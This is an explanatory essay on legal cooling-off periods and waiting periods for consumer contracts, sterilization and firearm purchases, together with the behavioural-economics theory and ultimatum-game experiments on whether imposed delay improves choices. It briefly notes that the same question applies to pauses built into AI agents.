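# Statutory Waiting Periods and Cooling-Off Rights for Irreversible Choices

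## How waiting periods and withdrawal rights work in law

A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which the law either postpones a decision's effect or lets the person take the decision back. Legislatures and agencies have attached such periods to door-to-door sales, home loans, sterilization, gun purchases, abortion, assisted dying and divorce. The usual reason is that people sometimes decide in a hot state, a passing condition such as anger, despair, desire or sales pressure, and choose differently than they would before or after it. The usual objection is that many people who have to wait knew what they wanted from the start, and some of them never get it. The evidence on how often delay prevents an act someone would have regretted, and how often it only gets in the way, varies considerably between fields. The same question now arises for AI agents (AI systems that pay, send or delete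 things through software on someone's behalf), since a developer could build in a pause between an agent's decision and its effect.

The term "cooling-off period" covers two legal devices. A waiting period, or hold, is a fixed time that must pass before a requested act can take effect. A withdrawal right lets a person undo an act, without giving a reason, for a fixed time after it takes effect. For example, a gun buyer under a waiting period has paid but does not yet have the gun, while a vacuum cleaner buyer with a withdrawal right already has the vacuum cleaner and can return it. A waiting period delays everyone subject to it, including people who never change their minds. A withdrawal right places no direct burden on buyers who keep their purchase, but it leaves the seller unsure for a while whether the sale is final.

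European mortgage law allows for both waiting periods and withdrawal rights. The European Union's *Directive 2014/17/EU* (2014) requires each member state to give home-loan borrowers at least seven days to compare offers and consider their decision. The state may provide this time as a "reflection period" before the contract, a withdrawal right after it, or a combination of the two. During a reflection period, the lender is bound by its offer, but the borrower may accept at any time. The reflection period therefore becomes a waiting period only if the state also uses the directive's option to forbid acceptance for some or all of the first ten days.

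### Where the rules differ

The trigger is the event that starts the period, such as a signature, a payment, a delivery or the start of a background check. If a parcel takes two weeks to arrive, a fourteen-day withdrawal period gives the buyer time to inspect the goods only if it starts at delivery rather than at the order. Length is the feature that legislators argue about, and it ranges from about three to thirty days in the laws below.

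Exceptions remove some acts or people from the rule, while a waiver lets a person give up the protection. Lawmakers who worry about pressure tend to forbid waivers, since a salesman who can talk someone into a contract can probably also talk them into signing away the right to cancel it. Sometimes an official has to check records during the waiting period, but often the law only requires that time pass.

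The remaining feature is the ending rule, which determines what happens when the time runs out. Either the act goes ahead by itself, or it goes ahead only if the person confirms or returns. The choice of rule matters because people forget, put things off, lose forms and miss buses. In an invented example, 100 people choose something, 10 of them change their minds during the period, and one person in five fails to take whatever step the law leaves to them. Under a withdrawal right, the contract stands unless the person cancels, so 8 of the 10 get out and 2 stay bound to something they no longer want. A hold that ends with the act going ahead unless somebody stops it also leaves 2 unwanted acts. If everyone must instead come back to complete the act, none of the 10 returns, so no unwanted act occurs, but 18 of the other 90 also fail to return. Each of those 18 is a lost wanted act, one that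 the person still wants after the delay but never obtains because of it. At any rate of inaction, the first rule lets some unwanted acts through and the second prevents some wanted ones, so two laws with the same number of days can produce opposite errors.

### Consumer contracts

The best-known American withdrawal right is the Cooling-Off Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission issued in 1972. *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) reviews the commission's original reasons for the rule. Salesmen were using deception to get into homes, pressuring customers, misrepresenting their goods and charging high prices for poor ones. The uninvited visit was also a nuisance in itself. Some commenters on the 2015 amendment thought little had changed, and a few suggested that people still sign contracts solely to get the salesman to leave.

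The rule applies to "door-to-door sales", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* defines broadly. The term covers any sale, lease or rental of consumer goods or services in which the seller solicits in person, even if the buyer invited the seller, and the buyer agrees somewhere other than the seller's place of business. That includes hotel rooms, fairgrounds, workplaces and dormitory lounges. Since 2015 the minimum price has been $25 for sales in the buyer's home and $130 elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission set the higher minimum because it saw less evidence of abuse outside the home and wanted to spare small vendors, such as souvenir sellers, the paperwork. The rule does not cover sales made wholly by mail, telephone or internet. It also exempts some in-person sales, including those by established car dealers at temporary sites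 and by sellers at arts and crafts fairs (Federal Trade Commission, 1995).

Under *The Rule*, section 429.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the buyer may cancel until midnight of the third business day after the sale. The seller must tell the buyer about this right aloud at the signing, print it in bold type near the signature line, and provide two copies of a cancellation form in the same language as the sales pitch. If the buyer cancels, the seller must return the money within ten business days, and the buyer must make the goods available for collection at home. If the seller has not collected them within 20 days, the buyer may keep them. The seller also may not transfer the buyer's promissory note to a finance company before midnight of the fifth business day. This keeps the sale easy to reverse, since otherwise a buyer could cancel on the second day and find that a finance company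 held the debt.

Sellers may not write a waiver into the contract. The rule's definitions allow a waiver only when the buyer made the first contact, needs the goods for a genuine emergency, and gives up the right in a signed, handwritten statement describing the emergency. The Direct Selling Association, a trade body, asked the commission to let companies substitute their own return policies, which it said were often more generous. The commission refused, reasoning that without a federal minimum, sellers could bargain down the cancellation right in the same high-pressure conversation that produced the sale.

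Home loans have a separate, older three-day right under the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. The U.S. Code's *Right of rescission as to certain transactions* applies when a lender takes a security interest in the borrower's main home, as with a second mortgage, but exempts loans to buy the home. The borrower may rescind until midnight of the third business day after the last of three events: the closing, delivery of the notice of the right, and delivery of the main loan disclosures. If the lender never delivers the notice and disclosures, the right lasts for up to three years, or until the borrower sells the home, according to the text of Regulation Z published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers the act. In *Jesinoski v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2015), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court described the right as unconditional for three days and conditional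 after that. It held that a borrower within the three years need only notify the lender in writing, without filing a lawsuit.

The statutory right to rescind also works partly as a hold, because Regulation Z forbids the lender to pay out the money, except into escrow, until the three days have passed and the lender is reasonably satisfied that the borrower has not rescinded. A borrower may waive the period for a genuine personal financial emergency, but must write their own statement, and lenders may not supply a printed form. Once the period ends, the loan goes ahead without further confirmation from the borrower.

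The general right in the European Union lasts longer and covers many more everyday purchases. Directive 2011/83/EU (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022) applies to "off-premises" contracts, roughly those the FTC rule covers, and to "distance" contracts, which include nearly everything people buy online. The consumer has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For services, the period starts when the parties conclude the contract. For goods, it starts when the consumer takes physical possession or, if one order arrives in several parcels, when the last one arrives. The later start for goods suggests that the right is meant both to give impulse buyers time to reconsider and to let online shoppers inspect goods as they could have in a shop. Member states may extend the period to 30 days for unsolicited home visits and sales excursions, where concern about pressure is strongest.

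The consumer must send a clear statement before the period expires and bears the burden of proving it. The trader must then refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days, but may withhold the refund until the goods or proof of posting arrives. The consumer usually pays for the return and for any loss in value caused by handling the goods more than was necessary to examine them. If the trader fails to mention the right, the period is extended by 12 months. If the trader supplies the information during those months, the period ends 14 days after the consumer receives it.

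Most of the many exceptions concern things that a trader cannot take back without a loss. Consumers cannot withdraw from a purchase of made-to-measure goods, food that spoils, heating oil once it has mixed with what was already in the tank, hygiene products once unsealed, or a hotel room for a particular night. The right also does not cover urgent repairs that the consumer requested, or goods and services whose price moves with financial markets, since a buyer could otherwise cancel within 14 days if the price fell and leave the seller with the loss.

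Consumers cannot waive the right by contract, but the directive comes close to allowing this for digital content such as films and games. The right ends once the download or stream begins if the consumer has expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right, and the trader has confirmed this. In practice, the consumer can give the agreement and acknowledgement by ticking a box at checkout.

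A newer law aims to make cancelling easier. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires traders who conclude contracts through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The function must stay available and prominent throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer enters a name, the contract and an address for the receipt, then presses a second button marked "confirm withdrawal", and the trader must send an acknowledgement showing the date and time. The requirement took effect on 19 June 2026, according to *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), a notice from ECC-Net, the EU's network of consumer advice centres. Directives bind traders only through national law, and *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*, an article on the Belgian legal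 news site Lexgo, reported that Belgium was late in passing its law, while France and Germany had provided for fines.

The same directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most financial services sold at a distance and 30 days for personal pensions. It also addresses inaction by requiring the trader to send a reminder of the right to withdraw if the consumer received the required information less than a day before becoming bound. The trader must send this reminder between one and seven days after the contract. Most of the other consumer rules here require notice only at or before signing, when the buyer is least inclined to think about cancelling.

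### Sterilization

The American rule on sterilization arose from abuse by the people offering the operation. In June 1973 staff of a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked a consent form with an X. In the lawsuit that followed, *Relf v. Weinberger*, Judge Gesell (1974) found that doctors and officials had coerced an unknown number of poor people into the operation by threatening to cut off their welfare benefits. Women on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, seemed to be the most frequent targets, and they were pressured at childbirth. One plaintiff's doctor had refused to treat her unless she agreed to have her tubes tied after the birth. Federally funded programs were then sterilizing an estimated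 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year.

Gesell barred federal money for sterilizing minors and people whom the law treated as incompetent to consent. For competent adults, the plaintiffs had proposed an elaborate hearing before each operation, but Gesell thought the government's written consent procedure reasonable and required only one change. Patients had to be told, aloud at the outset and in print at the top of the form, that they would not lose benefits by refusing. He did not require a waiting period. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare included a 72-hour wait in its guidelines after the Relf case, according to *Fighting Sterilization Abuse*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine of politically radical scientists. The article dismissed the guidelines as minimal. Seventy-two hours could begin and end within a single hospital stay, so a woman who signed under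 pressure around the time she gave birth might still have the operation before she went home.

The department replaced that rule in November 1978, and the main terms of the new rule remain. Under the Medicaid version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the operation must take place at least 30 and no more than 180 days after the patient consents. The patient must be 21 or older and mentally competent. A parallel rule for Public Health Service programs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, sets the same age and time limits and was still in force in June 2026. Both rules are enforced through federal funding. Under the Medicaid rule, the federal government must withhold its share of the cost if the conditions are not met. The rule imposes no wait on a woman with private insurance who wants the same operation from the same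 surgeon.

The 30-day wait starts when the patient signs, and the regulation is unusually explicit about when a signature counts. Staff may not obtain consent from anyone who is in labor or childbirth, seeking or having an abortion, or under the influence of alcohol or drugs. This is close to a statutory list of hot states. It also provides some of the protection that people credit to the 30 days, because a rule against taking consent in the delivery room would block the abuse Gesell described even with a much shorter wait.

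Two events shorten the period to 72 hours: premature delivery and emergency abdominal surgery. For a premature delivery there is a further condition, that the patient signed at least 30 days before the expected date. Take a woman due on June 30 who signs on May 25 and gives birth on June 1. Only a week has passed, but she signed 36 days before her due date, so Medicaid can pay for a sterilization during that hospital stay. If she signs on June 5 instead and gives birth on time, 25 days have passed, no exception applies, and she has to come back on or after July 5. There is no waiver for a patient who is certain, or who has had several children and asked for the operation each time. (Physicians' groups have proposed changes to the rule.)

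Nothing has to happen during the 30 days. The patient may withdraw consent at any point without losing care or benefits. Shortly before the operation, the surgeon must explain this again, along with the facts that the operation is permanent and that temporary methods of contraception exist. The patient therefore faces the decision twice, a month or more apart. After the 30 days, a patient who still wants the operation has to take the next step, because it can go ahead only if the patient and a surgeon are in the same place with the signed form. After 180 days the consent lapses and the process starts again.

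### Firearms

The United States had a federal waiting period for handgun purchases for less than five years. Under the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act of 1993, which took effect in February 1994, a licensed dealer had to send a handgun buyer's details to the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lived, then wait up to five business days before handing over the gun. The officer was to use that time to check for a criminal record or another legal bar to the purchase.

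Congress thus designed the wait mainly to allow time for a check, though it may also have been useful as time for reflection. If the officer reported early that nothing barred the sale, the dealer could deliver the handgun at once. The wait did not apply to buyers with a recent state permit, to sales in states that ran adequate checks of their own, or to anyone with a written statement from the police that they needed a handgun because of a threat to their life or to a member of their household. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local officers to run the checks, but dealers continued to observe the waiting period.

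The five-day provision was an interim one, and it expired in November 1998 when the National Instant Criminal Background Check System opened. Dealers now contact that system for long guns as well as handguns, and most answers come back within minutes. If none has come after three business days, federal law allows the dealer to complete the sale. People sometimes describe this as a three-day federal waiting period, which is a mistake. It sets no minimum for the buyer. It limits how long the government may take, and its ending rule favors the sale. (Since 2022 the limit has stretched to ten business days for buyers under 21 whose juvenile records need a closer look.)

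True waiting periods for guns are now a matter of state law, and most states have none. California has had one in some form since 1923. Under the statutes in force in 2025, about a dozen states and the District of Columbia made at least some buyers wait, usually for three to fourteen days. Florida, Illinois and Colorado required three days or 72 hours, Rhode Island seven days, California ten days, Washington ten business days, and Hawaii fourteen days from the application for a permit. Some of these laws cover every firearm, and others cover only handguns or certain rifles. Gun owners have challenged several of them in court.

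The waiting periods also start at different points. Florida's starts at payment and excludes weekends and holidays, so a buyer who pays on a Friday may wait until the middle of the following week. Colorado's starts when the background check begins. If the check takes longer than three days, dealers in both states must hold the gun until it is complete. Florida exempts concealed-carry license holders, presumably on the view that someone who already owns and carries a gun gains no new means of harm from another.

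The dealer keeps the gun during the wait, and buyers are not asked to reconsider. When the period ends, they have to return to the shop to collect the gun before their federal background check expires. The check is valid for only 30 days from when the dealer first contacts the background check system. This deadline resembles the one for sterilization, though the time frame is shorter and the final step is much easier.

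### The three bodies of law compared

| | Consumer contracts | Sterilization with US federal funds | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Withdrawal right; for US home loans, also a hold on the money | Waiting period | Waiting period |
| Trigger | US: the sale, or for home loans the last of closing, notice and disclosures. EU: delivery for goods, contract for services | Signature on the consent form | Payment, permit application or start of the background check, depending on the state |
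| Length | US: three business days. EU: 14 days, in some cases 30 | 30 days | Brady Act, 1994–1998: up to five business days. States: usually 3 to 14 days; most have none |
| Main exceptions | US: sales wholly by mail, phone or internet; loans to buy a home. EU: bespoke, perishable, unsealed or date-specific purchases | 72 hours for premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery | Brady Act: permit holders, threat to life. Florida: concealed-carry license holders |
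| Waiver | US: only for a personal emergency, in the buyer's own written statement. EU: none, apart from consent to an immediate start for digital content | None | No general waiver |
| During the period | Usually nothing; EU reminder for some financial services | Nothing until the surgeon repeats the explanation before the operation | Background check |
| Ending rule | The contract stands unless the consumer cancels | The patient must return; consent lapses after 180 days | The buyer must return; the federal check lapses after 30 days |

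An irreversible choice is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with effort or expense out of proportion to the choice. Most purchases are easy to reverse. The buyer returns the goods, the seller returns the money, and the only loss is postage and a little time. The EU directive removes the withdrawal right for purchases that are hard to reverse, such as a suit cut to measure or a concert that has already taken place. Borrowing against a home can also be hard to reverse, since a bad loan can end in the loss of the house, but there American law provides a right to cancel and adds a hold.

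Sterilization is irreversible mostly in the second sense of the definition. The regulation requires staff to tell patients that it is "considered to be irreversible", which is right for practical purposes. Surgeons can sometimes rejoin the tubes, and in vitro fertilization can bypass them, but neither is sure to work, both are expensive, and public insurance seldom covers them. A right to withdraw after the operation would therefore help someone on Medicaid very little, so only a waiting period can offer useful protection.

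Waiting periods for guns delay a reversible act, the purchase, in order to prevent an irreversible one, a shooting, which is often self-inflicted. The wait must keep the gun out of reach until the crisis has passed, which is possible only if the buyer has no other gun at home. A right to return the gun within three days could not replace the wait, because the buyer could use the gun during that time.

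## Theory: when delay should help and when it should fail

A cooling-off period can improve a choice only if something relevant changes before it ends. A mood may pass, a reward may stop being immediate, a parcel may arrive, a salesman may leave, or new facts may emerge. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study of rule-making, describes waiting-period laws as a "temporal decoupling of choice and action". Explanations of why this gap should help have different implications for how long it should last, whether the law should impose a hold or grant a withdrawal right, and how the period should end.

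### Hot states and projection bias

People in a hot state usually know that it will pass. Their mistake, according to Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), is to underestimate how much their wishes will change when it does. The three economists call this projection bias. In their model, a person in state s′ (hungry, say) tries to predict how much they will enjoy something, c, in a later state s. The true answer is u(c, s), but the person predicts

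(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. In between, they get the direction of the change right and its size wrong.

Some of the best evidence concerns hunger, which everyone has plenty of practice predicting. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues recount, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would get it just after lunch, 42 percent picked something unhealthy if they were hungry when they chose, compared with 26 percent if they had just eaten. In another study, heroin addicts in treatment valued an extra dose of their medication, to be given five days later, almost twice as highly when researchers asked them just before their regular dose as when they asked just after it.

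The same error leads people to buy too many durable goods. Suppose a tent gives its owner an average of 1 unit of enjoyment a day for 100 days and costs 120, so it is not worth buying. A shopper with α = 0.5 visits on a day when they value camping at 1.6. They expect future days to be worth 1.3 on average, so they value the tent at 130 and buy it. On a dull day they would undervalue the tent, but that error usually does less damage because they can come back another day, whereas a purchase is hard to undo. If one day in five is exciting enough to trigger the purchase, someone who visits the shop on ten separate days has an 89 percent chance of buying the tent.

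Now suppose the sale takes effect only if the shopper confirms it a week later. They have to be keen on both days, and over ten such attempts the chance of a purchase falls to about a third. This protects them from buying because of a good mood, but a bad mood can now stop them from making a worthwhile purchase. If the tent cost 80, for example, they ought to buy it, but they would fail to confirm on any day when camping appealed to them at less than 0.6.

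A hold also has to outlast the hot state. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, whose will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, changed by an average of 30 percent within 12 hours and by more than 60 percent within 30 days. They add that much suicidal behavior seems to follow an impulse or a fairly short period of misery. If most such crises pass within days, a short wait for a gun should provide most of the benefit, and extra weeks should add little. A ten-day wait probably won't outlast a buyer's depression that has already lasted for months.

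A calm person deciding about a situation they have never been in can misjudge it as badly as someone in a rage. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept a grueling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42 percent of people who had cancer. The natural reading is that the healthy people were the ones projecting their current preferences onto illness.

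### Present bias

A hot state changes what a person wants, whereas present bias gives extra weight to immediate effects regardless of mood. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) sets out the standard version, in which an effect felt now has a weight of 1 and an effect felt x periods later has a weight of β × δ^x. The δ represents ordinary impatience, which is negligible over a few days, and a β below 1 represents the bias.

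Suppose β is 0.6, and an act brings a benefit of 100 now and a cost of 150 later. The person values the act at 100 − 0.6 × 150 = +10 and goes ahead. If both effects lie in the future, the value is 0.6 × (100 − 150) = −30, and the person declines. O'Donoghue and Rabin favor judging the act by the long-run view, in which β equals 1. By that standard the act loses 50 and is a mistake, though they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on which standard to use.

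A waiting period would prevent this act by deterring the request itself, so no later reflection is needed. Someone who has to ask today for a thing that arrives next week sees both the benefit and the cost in the future, and does not ask. The wait can be short. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that nearly all of the bias concerns the immediate present, and they cite as support the little sign of bias in experiments that postpone every payoff. On this account, a thirty-day hold should be hardly more effective than a hold of a few days.

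The ending rule can undo this effect. If people can file a request without committing and make the real decision at the counter a week later, the benefit is immediate again on that day and the sum returns to +10. A fresh decision at the end helps someone who made the request in a passing rage, but it gives a present-biased person a second chance to give in.

In the model, it matters when people feel an effect, rather than when they pay. The cost of most purchases is going without something else later, whatever the date of the payment, so postponing delivery should matter more than postponing the bill. The American hold on the money from a second mortgage would then mainly help borrowers who are short of cash and would spend the money at once. For durable goods such as the tent, Loewenstein and colleagues consider present bias a weaker explanation than projection bias, since most of the enjoyment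 comes later anyway.

People who know they are present-biased may welcome a hold, while those who do not know it will see it only as a nuisance. Low demand for voluntary holds is therefore poor evidence that nobody needs them.

### Missing information

Both of these errors can affect a buyer who has all the facts and is under no outside pressure. In *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller treats such errors as one of three grounds for withdrawal rights. The other two are buyers' lack of information about the goods and outside influences that distort their preferences. He argues that in each case the benefits must clearly exceed the costs, and he thinks European law grants the right far too freely.

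Whether time supplies the missing information depends on the product. Buyers can judge loose fruit in a shop by looking at it, so they need no right to return it. They can judge a jacket from a website only once it has arrived, so a waiting period before delivery is no use, while the European withdrawal right, which runs from delivery, can help. With legal advice or medical treatment, a layperson may be unable to judge the quality even afterwards, and a fortnight to reconsider will not change that.

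The right to return goods also costs sellers money, because used goods lose value. In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) model the trade-off between what buyers learn and what sellers lose. In a hypothetical case, a buyer finds that a coat doesn't suit her and now values it at 40. Returning it creates 25 of value if the shop can resell it for 65, but destroys 10 if wear and packaging have cut its resale value to 30. Ben-Shahar and Posner conclude that a right to withdraw has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule that the parties can contract out of. They also point out that American shops often offer returns although the law seldom requires it.

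Sellers have good reasons to offer generous returns. A shop with good products can afford such a policy more easily than a shop with bad ones, so buyers can judge quality partly by the policy. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* adds that a seller who loses money when customers cancel has less reason to talk them into the wrong product, which makes the seller's advice more believable.

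Eidenmüller agrees that the market can handle this problem, but he objects to a default rule because many firms would remove the right in their standard terms, and the consumer would still have no say. He would require online sellers to offer two contracts, one with a right to withdraw and a slightly cheaper one without it. The price difference would work like an insurance premium, which people who never return anything could avoid paying. He doubts that overconfident shoppers would decline the insurance and regret it, because people tend to overestimate small risks and anyone who shops online often will soon learn whether they need it.

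### Pressure from a seller or official

Offering a choice between contracts with and without a withdrawal right does not help a customer under pressure, because the seller can push them into choosing the one without it. Lawmakers tend to forbid waivers for the same reason. Eidenmüller therefore supports a mandatory withdrawal right for doorstep sales and for sales excursions, where the customer cannot easily leave without buying. He would not extend it to every sale away from business premises. He argues that shops can be just as pushy and that it is often harder to end a conversation on the seller's premises. Wagner (2010), in *Mandatory Contract Law*, goes further and disputes the general premise that consumers are the weak party and need mandatory protection.

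Delay works against pressure only if the pressure stops. A salesman usually goes away, and the customer can then read the contract and ask a relative about it. The officials in the Relf litigation could threaten to cut off a patient's welfare benefits, and a patient who believed the threat would be just as frightened thirty days later. Her protection has to come from the assurance that she will keep her benefits if she refuses. Judge Gesell ordered that assurance but no waiting period. Pressure from a domineering husband, or from a doctor whom the patient will go on seeing, also continues through the wait.

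Complicated contracts are a harder case. *Right of Withdrawal*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, lists time to study complex terms and compare offers among the purposes of the right. Eidenmüller doubts that people understand a credit agreement any better in the two weeks after signing it than in the two weeks before. He still accepts a mandatory right for credit, timeshares and life insurance because the financial consequences can be grave, sales staff often apply pressure, and buyers can use the time to get advice. He makes this argument somewhat reluctantly, and it depends heavily on buyers actually seeking advice.

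### The option value of waiting

Waiting can also benefit a person with no biases. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which deals with decisions such as whether to build on wilderness. Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. The OECD defines this benefit, called "quasi-option value", as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

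Suppose a development brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 120 with probability 0.4. Building now has an expected value of 60 − 48 = +12, so it looks worthwhile. If the planner waits a year, the gain shrinks to 90, but by then the planner knows which case applies and builds only in the good one. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 90 = 54, which is 42 more than building now, even for a risk-neutral planner.

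The argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. If the year brings no news, the planner faces the same gamble with a smaller payoff, and the gamble is worth 54 − 48 = 6, half its value before the wait. If the planner could undo a bad development for a total loss of 5, building at once and correcting any mistake later would be worth 60 − 2 = 58, more than waiting.

Sterilization fits the argument for delay fairly well, since it is practically irreversible and some patients are unsure. But the American rule does not require anything informative to happen during the thirty days. Anything a patient learns has to come from elsewhere, such as a conversation with a partner or the health of a newborn, and a patient who has considered the operation for years may learn nothing.

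Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A patient who misses a sterilization operation may become pregnant, a terminally ill person may die before the period ends, and someone with a violent former partner may need a gun immediately. In such cases, the option-value argument favors whichever course keeps more possibilities open, which may well be acting now.

### Where delay fails or costs too much

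Legislators cannot tell in advance who is about to make a mistake, so they have to write one rule for everybody. In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), Camerer, Issacharoff, Loewenstein and colleagues argue for "asymmetric paternalism", under which a rule passes if it greatly helps people who make errors and places little or no burden on others. This test is meant to appeal even to readers who distrust paternalism. A cooling-off period seems to be a model example, because hasty buyers can get out of a bad contract and careful buyers can ignore the right to cancel. The main dispute is over whether hasty buyers do benefit and whether the burden on everyone else is small.

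Inertia reduces the benefit. Returning a purchase takes effort now and brings a refund later, so the present bias that led to the purchase also discourages the return. Suppose the effort costs 10, the refund is worth 15, and β is again 0.6. Returning the item today is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1, while returning it tomorrow seems worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = +3. A buyer who is unaware of the bias plans to return it tomorrow, and makes the same plan the next day. On the last day the buyer can no longer postpone, but returning the item is still worth −1, so the buyer keeps it. Extra days would not help. If a simpler procedure cut the effort to 8, the buyer would still put off the return, but would make it on the last day because it would then be worth +1. This is a good argument for the European withdrawal button, but a weak one for extending the period from 14 days to 30.

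Buyers also grow attached to what they have. Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which people who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. People fail to foresee this attachment. When participants imagined owning a mug, they named lower selling prices than they did once they had it. Customers may therefore buy things in the mistaken belief that they can easily undo the purchase, and a withdrawal right could encourage some of the purchases it is supposed to correct. A waiting period largely avoids this problem because the goods stay in the shop.

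Eidenmüller is more concerned about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of admitting a bad choice, which leads buyers to notice only the reasons for keeping what they bought. To counter this, he once proposed that the contract should lapse at the end of the period unless the buyer confirmed it. He later decided against the idea because most buyers would have to confirm contracts they were happy with, and others would order things for a few days' use and let the contract lapse. He puts use of the cooling-off right in doorstep sales at 2 to 5 percent. This low rate could mean that nearly all the buyers were content or, if he is right about dissonance, that many had talked themselves into being content.

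Eidenmüller argues that in a competitive market, all customers pay, through higher prices, for the returns of the few who make them, including those who "borrow" a wedding dress for the day. A right to cancel every contract would also give people less reason to think before they sign and less chance to learn from bad purchases. He allows that some lessons are too expensive, as when the contract ruins the buyer. Sellers can also offset the gain to consumers by redesigning their contracts. *Optimal sales contracts with withdrawal rights* (2015) models how a seller would respond to a mandatory right and finds that the right could raise or lower overall welfare.

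Sellers can adjust their prices and contracts to a withdrawal right, but people subject to a waiting period often have to bear the burden directly. They may need to take a second day off work, pay another bus fare, or worry for a month. Some never manage the second visit. The wait does not improve the decisions of people who had made up their minds at the start.

### The net value of a hold

A simple formula puts the gains and losses from a hold on one scale:

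net value per request = p × d × L − (1 − p) × (c + f × B)

Here p is the chance that the requested act is a mistake, d is the chance that the hold stops a mistaken act, and L is the loss avoided when it does. The second half concerns people who are not making a mistake. Each of them bears a burden c from the delay and, with probability f, loses an act worth B to them.

Some illustrative figures show how much the value of a hold depends on the share of wanted acts it prevents. Suppose 2 percent of requests are mistakes, the hold stops half of them, and each mistake would cause a loss of 10,000. The gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 per request. Suppose also that the other 98 percent of requests are wanted, that delay causes a loss of 20 for each, and that 1 percent of these acts, worth 1,000 each, never happen. The loss is then 0.98 × (20 + 10), or about 29 per request, and the hold has a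 net value of about +71. If 20 percent of wanted acts never happen, the loss is 0.98 × (20 + 200), or about 216, and the net value is about −116. The hold breaks even when it prevents about 8 percent of wanted acts.

The ending rule affects both d and f. In the earlier example of 100 people, making everyone return prevented 2 unwanted acts but also 18 wanted ones. Requiring people to return is therefore better only if an unwanted act does more than nine times as much harm as a wanted act does good, which is plausible for suicide but unlikely for buying a vacuum cleaner.

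The formula leaves out higher prices and the cost of running the scheme, and it counts harm to third parties, such as the victim of a shooting, only if L includes it. Substitution lowers d, since the hold has not stopped a mistake that someone makes in another shop or by another method. The average also hides how the burden is distributed. If f is near zero for people with cars and flexible jobs and high for people without them, the hold can have a positive net value overall and still leave the poor worse off. The value of p depends on how a mistake is defined. Two possible definitions are O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard and later regret, and the same act can be a mistake under only one of them.

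Researchers can often count how many acts a law prevented, but that count includes both mistakes and acts people wanted, so it can make a harmful hold look more effective than a helpful one. In the figures above, the hold worth +71 reduces the number of acts by about 2 percent, and roughly half of the acts it prevents are mistakes. The hold worth −116 reduces the number by about 21 percent, roughly ten times as much, but about 19 in every 20 of the acts it prevents are ones people wanted.

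## Controlled experiments on imposed delay

If researchers randomly assign who has to wait, any later difference in choices must come from the wait, something that came with it, or chance. It is harder to tell whether the changed choices are better, and the experiments help only where one option is clearly worse, for example because it requires more work for the same pay.

### Unfair offers

Much of the research on cooling off uses the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Low offers tend to make responders angry, and responders often reject them. The game is therefore a simple way to put people in a mild hot state.

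Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University split 10 euros in pairs. In half of the pairs, the responder answered the offer at once, and both players then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, they filled in the questionnaire between the offer and the answer, which made the responder wait about ten minutes. Nobody who was offered 1 euro accepted at once, while 66 percent accepted after the wait. For offers of 2 euros, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 percent. Acceptance of higher offers did not differ significantly. The type of questionnaire, whether on favorite colors, intelligence-test puzzles or opinions on social justice, made no clear difference.

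These effects are very large for a ten-minute delay, but the sample is small. Each condition had 42 responders, and only those who received low offers count. The instructions told both players about the wait, and proposers who expected it made somewhat lower offers. Given how responders behaved, a proposer who cared only about money should have offered 5 euros without the delay and 1 euro with it. A known waiting period can therefore weaken the bargaining position of the person who has to wait. Grimm and Mengel also ask whether the immediate or the delayed answer shows what people really want. Their data cannot settle this, because someone who rejects 1 euro on principle and accepts it ten minutes later may have calmed down or may just have given in.

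Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer rejections after a delay, but no effect in the investment game, where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to send back. Delay may therefore weaken the urge to retaliate without changing how people repay a kindness. A follow-up study only partly supported the emotional explanation. People reported more satisfaction and less disappointment after a delay, yet the more satisfied they were, the more likely they were to reject the offer.

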